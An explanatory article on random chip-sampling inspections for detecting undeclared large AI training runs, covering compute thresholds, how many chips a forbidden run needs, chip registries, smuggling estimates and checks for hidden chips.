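# Sampling chips in data-center inspections to detect large AI training runs

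## What a chip-sampling inspection is

A chip-sampling inspection is a way to check whether a data center has secretly trained a very large AI model. An inspector picks some of the data center's processors at random and reads the records they hold of their past work. If many processors took part in a forbidden training run, even a small random sample will probably contain one of them. Researchers have proposed using such inspections to enforce national laws or international agreements on AI. No government or international body carries them out yet.

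### Why large models need many chips

A modern AI model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable numbers called weights. Training means finding good values for the weights. A computer runs the network on examples, works out how to change each weight slightly to improve the output, makes those changes, and repeats this thousands or millions of times. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights can run the model.

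A training run is all the computation that produces one such set of weights. Engineers measure its size in FLOP, each a single arithmetic operation on numbers with fractional parts. Lawmakers also use FLOP, because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it exists. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) described 10^26 FLOP as the emerging standard for additional scrutiny.

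Runs of this size need accelerators, which are specialised data-center processors, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs, that do many of these operations at once. Nvidia's H100 can do about 10^15 a second. At that rate, a single H100 would need more than 3,000 years to reach 10^26, so developers spread the work over thousands of chips for weeks or months.

Memory limits also push developers to spread a model across many chips. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2,000 gigabytes, which would fill 25 H100s before counting the working data that training also needs. Developers therefore split the weights into pieces called shards and place one on each chip, as *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) explains. The chips keep their shards synchronized by exchanging results over very fast links, which *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms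 for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes as essential for training frontier systems with current techniques. So at any moment during a run, each chip's memory contains an up-to-date piece of the model. A copy of that piece taken at a random moment is called a weight snapshot, and it is evidence of what the chip was doing.

### Why a sample can be enough

A facility might have 1,400 racks of 72 accelerator chips each, or 100,800 chips in all. Its operator, the company or state that runs the chips and must show compliance, declares that the chips are used only to serve finished models to customers and to train small new ones. The inspector wants to know whether some of the chips were used for an undeclared training run of 10^26 FLOP. Shavit supposes that one inspector could examine at least 1,000 chips a year. At 1,000 each, checking every chip would take about a hundred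 inspectors a full year.

Suppose the hidden run used one chip in ten. The inspector has to find evidence on only one of those chips, so the operator has to remove or disguise it on all 10,080. If examining an involved chip always exposed the run, a random sample of fifty chips would miss it in only about one inspection in 200. Real examinations will be less reliable, so the sample has to be larger. Sabotaging the logs is risky for the operator, because a chip with a damaged logging mechanism is itself grounds for suspicion.

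Shavit assumes that the operator is a "covert adversary", a term from the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell for a party that will break the rules for gain, but only if it can still appear to comply. To deter such a party, an inspection scheme only has to make detection likely enough that cheating isn't worth the risk. Companies that face fines or prosecution fit this description fairly well, as do states that value the treaty they would lose. As a precedent, Shavit cites Russia, which allowed random American inspections of its missiles under the START treaties in exchange for certainty that the United States was keeping to the same limits.

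Chip sampling works poorly against a state that has decided to abandon its commitments and race to train a powerful model, since that state may bar the inspectors. Shavit would treat a refusal as an indication of guilt, as in a financial audit, and Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that nuclear non-proliferation works on a similar presumption. But knowing about a violation does not undo it, because once training is over, the operator can copy the weights without anyone noticing. As a partial remedy, Shavit proposes sampling on a rolling basis to look for runs that have reached only a fraction of the forbidden size, though this takes more examinations.

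### Where the idea came from

Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard University, published the scheme in March 2023. It combines measures on the chip, at the data center and along the supply chain. Each chip's built-in software (firmware) saves snapshots of the weights at random moments and records a hash of each, a short fingerprint that changes if the data change but reveals nothing useful about them. The data center's operator keeps a training transcript for every run, containing the code, the settings, the order of the data and the intermediate weights. Inspectors can't interpret a hash on its own, so when they find one on a chip, the operator must produce the transcript that accounts for it. The two sides then test whether the training described in the transcript would have led to that snapshot. Governments track who owns each chip to prevent cheats from training on chips that inspectors can't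 sample.

Chips could in principle send their logs to the inspector over a network, without a visit. Shavit adds physical examination because an owner with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its electronic protections. Most such attacks damage the hardware, and an inspector who handles the chip afterwards can look for the damage, especially if the packaging is tamper-evident, meaning it visibly shows interference. Sampling makes this slow, hands-on check practical for a very large stock of chips. An operator who does not want foreign inspectors in the building could send the selected chips to a neutral site.

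Shavit's design left some problems open. For example, accelerators also run climate models and other scientific work, and he saw no straightforward way to tell such work from training. Some chips would therefore need an exemption from logging, and the guarantee would cover only the chips that the operator lets the inspector monitor.

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (April 2023), Mauricio Baker, then at Stanford University, asked which methods from nuclear treaties could verify a state's account of its AI chips, and sketched two inspections that rely on random samples. In a "diversion detection inspection", which Baker takes from Shavit, inspectors name a random set of registered chips and check that each one is where the operator says it is. In a "tampering detection inspection", they test the sampled chips for interference with required design features.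 Baker wanted inspections to come often at short notice and at random times.

In his study of the nuclear record, Baker found no case in which a state had diverted a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under comprehensive international safeguards. But the same safeguards repeatedly failed to detect facilities that states had not declared. An inspector can only sample chips that are on a list, so leaving chips off it would create the same gap.

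### Identity, tampering and usage

Many later proposals use random samples more narrowly than Shavit intended, to check only that chips are present or that nobody has tampered with them. The inspector can confirm that a chip is present from its serial number, and an intact seal or untouched circuit board is evidence that nobody has interfered with it. To learn what the chip has computed, the inspector needs a usage log.

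Identity checks are the most common variant. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose that countries report their data centers, keep a registry of the chips inside, and let inspectors check that a random sample of those chips is present. They considered this technically feasible immediately, but estimated that secure on-chip mechanisms were at least two years away. Belfield proposes random audits of a chip registry. He also describes a remote form of sampling, which he credits to Shavit. An auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that does not respond in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about the work it is doing.

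US export regulators also want to know where chips are. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) propose that inspectors check the serial numbers of a random sample at the buyer's data center, or demand at short notice that the buyer send back particular chips. *Tracking AI Chips*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), also discusses ways for regulators to determine a chip's location. Even checking serial numbers can fail. Avellar and Grunewald cite a 2026 US indictment alleging that smugglers used dummy servers with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers to stand in for machines already shipped to China.

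Inspectors who read a chip's logs also check its identity and look for tampering, because a log is of little use if it comes from the wrong chip or an altered one. Identity and tampering checks alone would not reveal a forbidden training run, since an operator could pass them with genuine, unaltered chips that had spent the previous three months on one.

### The position in December 2026

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for an international agreement on AI. Seven include on-site inspectors, and six include challenge inspections, which allow inspectors to investigate a site under suspicion. Four include verification mechanisms on the chips.

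*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, one of the eight, is a full draft treaty from November 2025. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival. The draft prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. States would have to place every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s in a declared facility and submit a register of the chips, with serial numbers where available, updated at least every 90 days. An inspector could draw a sample from such a register, but the draft relies on more intrusive, continuous verification on site, which may include resident inspectors, cameras, power measurements and re-running declared work. Where those methods cannot provide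 enough assurance, the operator must switch the hardware off. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need ongoing physical access at first, and hope that tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips will later reduce the number of inspections.

They also write that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that even with a treaty in force, checks on chip use would cover only the chips inspectors know about, and a determined violator might keep a small secret data center.

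Domestic law has not gone further. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them. In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed to voluntary safety standards that include independent audits (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). The closest existing practice is probably the on-site check in US export control, which concerns where chips are. Avellar and Grunewald report that a small budget and outdated technology hamper the agency responsible.

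The lack of suitable hardware is a harder obstacle than the lack of inspectors. Ansari graded 20 proposed mechanisms on a four-point scale and rated physical inspection "currently deployable". Shavit's combination of snapshot logging and transcript checking was rated "requires R&D", the grade for ideas that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. Some of the necessary features exist. The H100 accepts only firmware with a valid cryptographic signature, can prove to an outside party which firmware it is running, and has counters for its operations, data transfers and power use. But its makers designed those counters for debugging, an owner can access them through the firmware, and they do not record the weights. No accelerator on sale appears to write the log that Shavit's scheme needs.

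A new chip would not solve the problem quickly either. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, and another four years for such chips to become widespread enough. In 2023, Shavit worried about the hundreds of thousands of accelerators already sold, many without the necessary security features. Koopmanschap and Barten, using figures from the research group Epoch AI, now put the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million. An inspector who drew a random sample today could confirm that the chips were present and look for signs of physical interference, but could not tell from them whether they had trained a forbidden model.

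### The steps of an inspection

Suppose the hardware problem is solved at the example facility, so all 100,800 accelerators carry working logging firmware and the operator keeps transcripts. An inspection then follows these steps.

1. The inspector works out the footprint of the forbidden run, the number of chips that the operator would have needed to complete 10^26 FLOP in the time available.
2. The operator supplies the sampling frame, the list of chips from which the sample will come, and the inspector checks that it is complete. A chip missing from it can never come up.
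3. The inspector settles on a detection probability, the chance that at least one sampled chip yields evidence if there was a forbidden run, and calculates how many chips to examine.
4. The inspector decides whether to draw single chips, servers or whole racks.
5. The inspector chooses the date and, if the operator has several sites, the place.
6. The two sides draw the sample by a random procedure that neither can predict or steer.
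7. The operator leaves the selected chips in place, under observation, until the examination begins.
8. The inspector confirms each chip's serial number, reads the hashes in its log and looks for tampering. The operator produces the transcripts that account for the hashes, and the two sides test them.
9. The inspector decides how much confidence a clean sample deserves, or what to do about a chip whose records do not add up.

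## Working out how many chips a forbidden training run needs

A rule against large training runs sets its limit in FLOP, but inspectors sample chips, so they first have to work out how many chips a run over the limit would need.

### The calculation

A chip working at a steady rate completes a fixed number of operations a day. Dividing the size of the run by that number gives the chip-days the run needs. Dividing again by the length of the run in days gives the number of chips:

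chips = run size in FLOP ÷ (operations per chip per day × days)

The number of operations a chip performs per day depends on its peak speed, which the manufacturer publishes, and on utilisation, the fraction of that peak the chip achieves during training. Utilisation stays well below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

Suppose that each chip in the example facility has a peak speed of 2.25×10^15 operations a second, a little over twice that of an H100, and that training reaches 40% of that peak. Each chip then completes about 7.8×10^19 operations a day, so a run of 10^26 FLOP needs 1.29 million chip-days. To finish in 90 days, the operator needs about 14,300 chips, which would fill 199 of the facility's 1,400 racks, or 14%.

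The answer moves a good deal when the assumptions change:

| Assumptions for a run of 10^26 FLOP | Chips | Full racks of 72 | Share of 100,800 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example chip, 40% utilisation, 16-bit numbers, 90 days | 14,300 | 199 | 14% |
| H100 instead (10^15 operations a second) | 32,200 | 447 | 32% |
| Full utilisation | 5,700 | 80 | 5.7% |
| 8-bit numbers at twice the speed | 7,100 | 100 | 7.1% |
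| 360 days | 3,600 | 50 | 3.5% |
| Full utilisation, 8-bit numbers and 360 days together | 715 | 10 | 0.7% |

The 8-bit row reflects numerical precision, the number of bits the chip uses to store each number. Chips handle shorter numbers faster, so an operator who can train at lower precision needs fewer chips to reach the same count of operations. Halving the bits usually doubles the speed, but the gain can be larger. In a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov puts the 8-bit speed of Nvidia's Rubin chips at 4.4 times their 16-bit speed. An inspector has to read a data sheet with care because it lists a separate speed for each number format, and some of the highest figures apply only when half of the weights are zero. The rule should also specify whether an 8-bit operation counts the same as a 16-bit one.

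### Planning for the smallest plausible footprint

An inspector should plan for the smallest number of chips the operator could plausibly have used. If the inspector sizes the sample for a run on 14,300 chips but the operator used only 3,600, the inspector will overestimate the chance of detecting the run. Assuming too few chips only means checking more of them than necessary, because a sample large enough to detect a small run is even more likely to detect a large one.

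For utilisation, Shavit assumes that training spreads perfectly over the chips and uses their full speed. No real run achieves this, but the alternative is to rely on a figure that the operator can influence and the inspector can't easily check. Baker and colleagues say that estimating the highest utilisation a given job could reach on a given cluster is an open research problem.

Duration has no such natural limit. A patient operator could in principle train on very few chips, as long as the model fits in their memory, but a slower run gives inspectors more chances to visit before it ends. The last row of the table is best read as a lower bound, because it assumes perfect efficiency, low precision and a year of undisturbed work, which few operators could count on. With perfect efficiency and low precision but only 90 days, the run needs about 2,900 chips, or 2.8% of the facility. That seems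 a more sensible basis for a cautious plan, and it is still only a fifth of the first estimate.

### Why the guarantee starts at twice the limit

Even a run with a large footprint produces no incriminating evidence until it crosses the compute limit. If the limit is 10^26 FLOP, a weight snapshot taken at 6×10^25 FLOP does not prove a violation, because the operator could have stopped the run right after it. If a run stops just past the limit, its chips have almost no time to record an incriminating snapshot.

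Shavit therefore guarantees detection only for runs of at least twice the limit. Such a run does at least half its computation after passing the limit, so every snapshot from its second half is evidence of a violation. In the example, a run of 2×10^26 FLOP on 14,300 chips would take 180 days, and snapshots from the last 90 would incriminate the operator.

Detection gets gradually harder below that point. In Shavit's worked example, each chip takes snapshots at random times, once every ten days on average. A run of 1.1×10^26 FLOP on the same 14,300 chips would spend its last nine days above the limit, during which about 59% of the chips would record an incriminating snapshot. If the run were only 1% over the limit, about 9% of the chips would record one. That is still more than 1,200 chips, but the inspector would need a much larger sample to have the same chance of finding one of them.

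Shavit suggests that lawmakers who want the full guarantee at 10^26 could set the legal limit at half that, though this would also restrict developers whose runs fall between the two figures. He also argues that missing a run less than twice the limit may not matter much, because models improve slowly as computation grows.

Later measurements give a rough idea of how slowly capability rises with training compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale. It modelled capability as k × log(training compute) + b, where b stands for the quality of the algorithms, and estimated k at 0.168 on average. Doubling the compute therefore adds 0.168 × ln 2, or about 0.12 points. The best models were gaining about 0.55 points a year, so a run at twice the limit would be roughly two and a half months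 ahead of an otherwise identical run at the limit. Whether that lead is tolerable depends on what the limit is meant to prevent.

### Whether dangerous runs are still large

Chip sampling and much AI regulation rest on the premise that the most dangerous models come from very large training runs. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10^26 FLOP to define frontier models, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

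In December 2026, Kaplan (2026) seriously weakened the premise by publishing internal training data from the AI developer Anthropic, where he is chief science officer, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that set new performance records, as Radar Digital reported in *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. Many took considerably less. backslashN cites a clarification from Anthropic that the figure covers the later stages of training as well as the first. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer might in future stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run.

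An inspector enforcing a limit of 10^26 FLOP would have had no grounds to object to most of those models, even with a perfect record of every chip. Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25 FLOP. On the first row's assumptions, a run of that size needs about 1,430 chips, or 20 racks. A run of 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, needs 143 chips on the same assumptions, which fit in two racks out of 1,400.

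The largest runs probably remain well above these thresholds. Nesov points out that "most" allows for exceptions, and guesses that training Claude Fable 5, a more capable model than Anthropic's Opus line at the time, took about 3×10^26 FLOP. He expects the company's next large pretraining run to need about 1.5×10^27, which would occupy every chip in the example facility for more than six months. These are one commenter's estimates from indirect evidence, and Anthropic has not published the figures. If they are roughly right, sampling could still catch an attempt to build the largest models, but it would be less effective against an operator willing to settle for a slightly less capable one.

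### How better algorithms shrink the footprint

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that the training compute needed to reach a given point on their capability scale falls sixfold each year. When they compared only the models with the most efficient algorithms at each date, they found a fall of about ninefold per year.

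Both numbers are very uncertain. Ho and colleagues estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models and found an annual gain of four- or fivefold with two of them and twentyfold with the third. Their full range runs from no improvement to a fiftyfold gain. Newer evidence is hard to interpret. The evaluation organisation METR estimated that OpenAI's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, has fallen four to ten times faster since early 2026 than in 2022 to 2025, but Radar Digital notes that progress on measures of capability did not speed up as much.

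If the sixfold estimate is right, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need 1.7×10^25 in a year, or about 2,400 of the example chips for 90 days. It would need 400 chips after two years and 66 after three, which is less than one rack. The run would by then use about 4.6×10^23 FLOP, between the training compute of the language models GPT-3 (2020) and Chinchilla (2022). Shavit estimates that training those models would take 10 and 19 H100s, respectively, for a year. No practical random sample from 100,800 chips would find a run that small.

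The decline may slow for an operator who tries to stay small, because many improvements help large runs more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which a technique saves 10% at 10^20 FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25 FLOP. Ho and colleagues lacked the data to test for such an effect and assumed the same rate at every scale. However, limits on computation do not seem to stop the research that produces these gains. Barnett (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found that strict limits would still have allowed half of the algorithmic innovations he catalogued.

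How the threshold should change depends on the rule's purpose. If lawmakers fear a particular capability, such as help with building a biological weapon, they have to keep lowering the threshold as algorithms improve, and a forbidden run then needs fewer chips. If they care mainly about models more capable than any before, the threshold can stay near the size of the largest current runs. Shavit relies on this second purpose when he expects the runs of greatest concern to remain detectable with few samples. Kaplan's disclosure weakens that argument because a model can now reach the frontier without an exceptionally large run.

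Regulators also face pressure to raise thresholds. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the European Union's 10^25 threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to either cope with a large number of qualifying models or raise the threshold over time. Raising it would make an inspector's work easier but let more capable models through. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using thresholds as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination, and combining them with other measures.

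As data centers grow, a forbidden run of fixed size becomes harder to detect, because the chance that a random sample includes one of its chips depends on the share of the site's chips it uses. Doubling the number of chips at a site halves that share. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* found that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

### Reinforcement learning

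The calculation so far treats training as one uniform activity, but developers first pretrain a model to predict text and then improve it with reinforcement learning. In this second stage, the model attempts many tasks, such as math problems or programming jobs, and a grader scores the attempts. The training software then adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely.

Reinforcement learning after pretraining can add a lot of capability. Kaplan's data show almost the same pretraining loss for Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, but scores of 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than its o3 model but scored 137 against o3's 149. A limit on pretraining alone would have restricted the weaker model first. Kaplan also warns that such a limit would push developers towards smaller pretrained models with much heavier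 reinforcement learning. A rule's FLOP count should therefore include both stages.

The operations in a training run are easier to count than to recognise on a chip. Much of the work in reinforcement learning is generating the model's attempts, which is the same kind of computation as answering customers' questions. The chips that do this run a copy of the model, which is updated from time to time, and do not calculate changes to the weights themselves. If generation took four-fifths of the operations in a 10^26 run at the same utilisation, only about 2,900 of the 14,300 chips would be doing the work that most clearly looks like training.

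The other 11,400 chips would still hold evidence, but it would be more ambiguous. Shavit suggests taking snapshots of models in ordinary use and verifying them much as one would verify training. This could establish which model a chip was running, but not whether the model's answers went to customers or to a grader. A series of snapshots might reveal more, since a model in reinforcement learning changes far more often than a released model. Generation tends to use less of a chip's peak speed than pretraining does, so the run would need more chips in total.

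Some capability comes from computation used after training, which the training count does not include. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) describes models that keep improving when they use far more computation on a task than they ever did in training. An operator could train such a model below the limit and make up part of the lost capability by using more computation when running it.

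### Runs split across sites

An operator with several data centers could divide a run among them. The run would need the same total number of chips, or slightly more if slow connections between sites leave some idle, but it would use a smaller share of the chips at each site. If the operator split the 14,300 chips evenly over four facilities like the one in the example, the run would use about 3,600 chips at each, or 3.5% of that facility's chips. An inspector who visits only one of the four and expects to find 14% will draw too small a sample.

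Pretraining is difficult to divide among sites because the chips have to exchange results constantly. Reinforcement learning is easier to divide because a remote site can generate attempts for some time before it needs new weights. The sites could also have different owners. Shavit worries that several companies could each contribute a few chips to a joint run, perhaps because their government forces them to.

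Shavit's answer is to treat all the operators as one and sample from their combined stock. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, that could mean looking for 14,300 chips among the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, a share of 0.07%. He accepts that this would take far more samples and might be feasible only for the very largest runs. It would also miss chips at undeclared sites. Baker and colleagues treat the search for hidden data centers and large scattered collections of chips as a separate task from accounting for the use of known ones.

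## Making a complete list of the chips to sample from

If a forbidden run uses only chips that are missing from the sampling frame, the chance of detecting it is zero, even if the inspector examines every chip on the list.

An operator might also split a run between listed and unlisted chips. Suppose the list for the example facility includes all 100,800 of its chips, and the operator has more hidden elsewhere. If L of the run's chips are on the list, a single random draw misses them with probability 1 − L/100,800, and fifty draws all miss them with probability about (1 − L/100,800)^50. The table applies this to a run on 14,300 chips, assuming that examining a chip used in the run always exposes it.

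| Chips in the run that are on the list | Share of the list | Chance that a sample of 50 finds one |
|---|---|---|
| 14,300 (all of them) | 14% | 99.95% |
| 7,150 | 7.1% | 97% |
| 1,430 | 1.4% | 51% |
| 143 | 0.14% | 7% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

An operator with a large hidden stock has little reason to use listed chips. For example, a run that takes 90 days on 14,300 chips would take 100 days on 12,870. If that many were unlisted, the operator could use only those and face no risk from sampling. With only 1,430 unlisted chips, the same run would take 900 days, so the operator would have to wait or risk using listed ones. An incomplete list can therefore still be useful, as long as the missing chips are too few to complete a forbidden run in a reasonable time.

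### Building the list

Shavit proposes an international directory of who owns each accelerator. It would start with a count of the chips made at each fabrication plant. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make chips with features of 14 nanometres or smaller, the size used for efficient training chips. A consortium of governments could monitor those production lines, for example with continuous video of the key machines. The consortium could detect new plants by tracking sales of lithography equipment, which prints circuits onto silicon.

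The plants produce wafers, discs of silicon that each hold many chips. Other facilities cut up the wafers and package the chips, but there are too many of these facilities to watch as closely. Shavit therefore wants a chain of custody, in which the last known holder is responsible for anything that goes missing. When a chip reaches its final owner, the directory links its serial number to that owner. Companies have done something similar by sending employees to watch a production run and follow the sealed crates to their destination, but Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* calls this expensive and prone to abuse.

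Counting chips at the plant gives a good total, but the plant's records may not show who will use the chips if a shell company places the order. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, China's Huawei relied in 2024 and 2025 on a stockpile of dies (chips before packaging) made by TSMC in Taiwan. McGuire (2026) reports in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that in November 2026 the US government reimposed restrictions meant to stop Chinese shell companies from having AI chips made at TSMC and Samsung.

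The directory also needs updating when owners resell or scrap chips. An owner could easily take working chips off the list by falsely reporting them as scrapped. If one in twenty of the example facility's chips failed each year, the operator would remove 5,040 entries a year. If those chips were actually working at another site, they could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 255 days. A sensible rule would require the operator to keep failed chips until an inspector has checked them. Shavit suggests an investigation whenever one owner reports a large number of chips lost or destroyed.

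Chips already in use are harder to list than new ones. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of the millions of chips in existence. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, each state would first find the clusters on its own territory, and the other states would then check that it had not hidden any. Scher and colleagues want intelligence agencies to start looking for clusters before the treaty takes effect, so that each side has a rough idea of what the other should declare. Data centers with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could be monitored in place, while owners of clusters with fewer than 1,000 would have to move their chips into a manageable number of shared sites.

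### Testing the list in both directions

Because the inspector has to find every chip in the sample, sampling can reveal listed chips that are missing, though not chips that were left off the list. If a chip is missing, the operator may have sold it or moved it to a secret site.

The reverse test starts on the data-center floor, where the inspector picks rack positions at random, reads the serial numbers of the chips there, and looks them up on the list. If 300 chips chosen this way are all listed, the inspector can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the chips on the floor are unlisted. In the example facility, about 1,000 chips could still be unlisted. The inspector has to choose the positions from the building itself, since the operator's floor plan may omit racks that hold unlisted chips.

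Both tests depend on genuine serial numbers. Allen's *Written Testimony* to the US Congress cites a news investigation that found smugglers copying the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other machines before an inspection. Shavit notes that manufacturers often burn the number into the chip, where an inspector can read it electronically as well as on the surface. Comparing lists from different sites would also help, because no number should appear twice.

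Purchase records provide another comparison. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) describes Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs since 2023. When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. Under the assumptions used for the example facility, the other 50,000 would be enough for three simultaneous runs of 10^26 FLOP. Nobody has established where they went, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none reached China. But the case shows that comparing a chip count with import records can reveal a very large gap even if nobody examines the logs.

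Neither test covers a room that the inspector does not know about.

### Where unlisted chips come from

US export controls have banned sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have moved large numbers there anyway. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of over 450,000 smuggled chips in 2024 and 2025. This is close to Epoch AI's central estimate of 466,000, which has a 90% range of 211,000 to 1,086,000. The newsletter ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 is in H100-equivalents and corresponds to only 378,000 chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calculates H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's.

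Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. It added up the chips that indictments and news reports describe as diverted or missing, about 157,000, and adjusted the total for false allegations and undetected smuggling. It also multiplied the number of sellers in China by their likely sales. The first estimate depends heavily on the share of smuggling that authorities and journalists have detected, which Epoch AI puts between 10% and 80%.

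Other evidence points to large-scale smuggling. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though it considered the data patchy and probably unreliable. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysian customs recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. *Covert Compute* (Kondi 2026) traces more chips through university purchases and shipments via Southeast Asia.

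The number of forbidden runs this stock could support depends on the types of chip in it. Epoch AI estimates that about 83% of the chips smuggled in 2024 were H100s or H200s and the rest were older A100s. In 2025, roughly half were B200s and B300s, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. The table combines those shares with Epoch AI's yearly totals and assumes, as before, 40% utilisation, 16-bit numbers and 90 days.

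| Chip type | Smuggled in 2024 and 2025 | Needed for one run of 10^26 FLOP | Runs possible at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 29,000 | 103,000 | 0.3 |
| H100 or H200 | 280,000 | 32,200 | 8.7 |
| B200 or B300 | 140,000 | 14,300 | 9.8 |

Together, the smuggled chips could carry out about 19 such runs at once. Someone would have to gather them first, though, and many are probably scattered among small buyers. One seller told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time. But some of the alleged schemes are much bigger, and the largest, involving servers from the American manufacturer Supermicro, covers about 80,000 chips.

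Chips smuggled into China are missing from American records, but a Chinese government that joined an agreement could find them and declare them for the inspectors' list, since selling them inside China is legal. The risk is that it would declare most of them and keep back enough for a secret training run.

Chip production in China could add more. SemiAnalysis forecast that 20,000 wafers a month from the Chinese chipmaker SMIC would be enough for millions of dies a month for Huawei's Ascend accelerators. An agreement that counted chips only at TSMC would miss these, so inspectors would also need access to Chinese plants.

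Some chips will be off the list by agreement. Shavit would exempt the small share that individuals buy, and perhaps some used for education and small-scale research. Military and intelligence agencies are a harder case because, as Scher and Thiergart warn, some data centers run classified government networks, and states may refuse to let foreign inspectors in. The parties could at least declare how many chips such sites hold and cap the number. Without a cap, an exempt site could be used for a training run that the agreement forbids. With a cap of 1,000 of the example chips, a site would need about three and a half years for a run of 10^26 FLOP.

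An operator can put unlisted chips in a concealed part of a declared data center or at a separate secret site. Baker and colleagues treat these as distinct problems because they need different checks. They also argue that a verification scheme is only about as strong as its weakest part, since a rational cheat will choose the route with the lowest chance of detection. Examining more of the listed chips does not help if a secret site is the easiest way to cheat.

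### Checking for hidden chips

Power accounting compares the electricity a site uses with what its declared equipment should need. If each rack in the example facility draws 130 kilowatts, the 1,400 declared racks draw 182 megawatts. Hiding the 14,300-chip run would take another 199 racks and add 26 megawatts, which should be easy to notice. But the most cautious 90-day plan allowed for a run on only 2,900 chips, which would fill about 40 racks and add 5 megawatts, or 3%. The declared chips' consumption could easily vary by more than that as their workload changes. The operator could also power the hidden racks from a separate supply, so the inspector has to trace the cables as well as read the meter.

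Secret sites are even harder to find this way. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. A run of 10^26 FLOP on 32,200 H100s could be split across seven sites of that size. Around 500 data centers worldwide already have more than 10 megawatts of capacity, and most data-center electricity goes to work other than AI, so each site could pass as an ordinary data center. Splitting a run makes it less efficient, but Scher and Thiergart think a state determined to cheat could easily afford a 30% increase in cost. The computation chips do per watt also grows about 1.6-fold each year, so a run of fixed size becomes harder to detect from its electricity use.

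Once a list of chips is accurate, monitoring what enters and leaves the building keeps it that way. Scher and Thiergart suggest cameras and perimeter controls, and cite nuclear weapons treaties as a precedent for such close monitoring. A full rack weighs more than a tonne, so it would be hard to move past a guarded exit. Individual chips would be easier to smuggle because they are small and a busy data center receives replacement parts all the time. Monitoring also can't detect chips that were hidden before it began.

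An inspector can look for hidden rooms by comparing the building with its plans, as nuclear inspectors do with the design information that states provide. The outside measurements should match the rooms inside, and every large power cable, cooling pipe and bundle of network fibre should lead to declared equipment. Forty racks might need only about 100 square metres, so a quick tour could miss them. The check works best during construction, before walls and floors cover the connections. The inspector would have to repeat it after any major building work.

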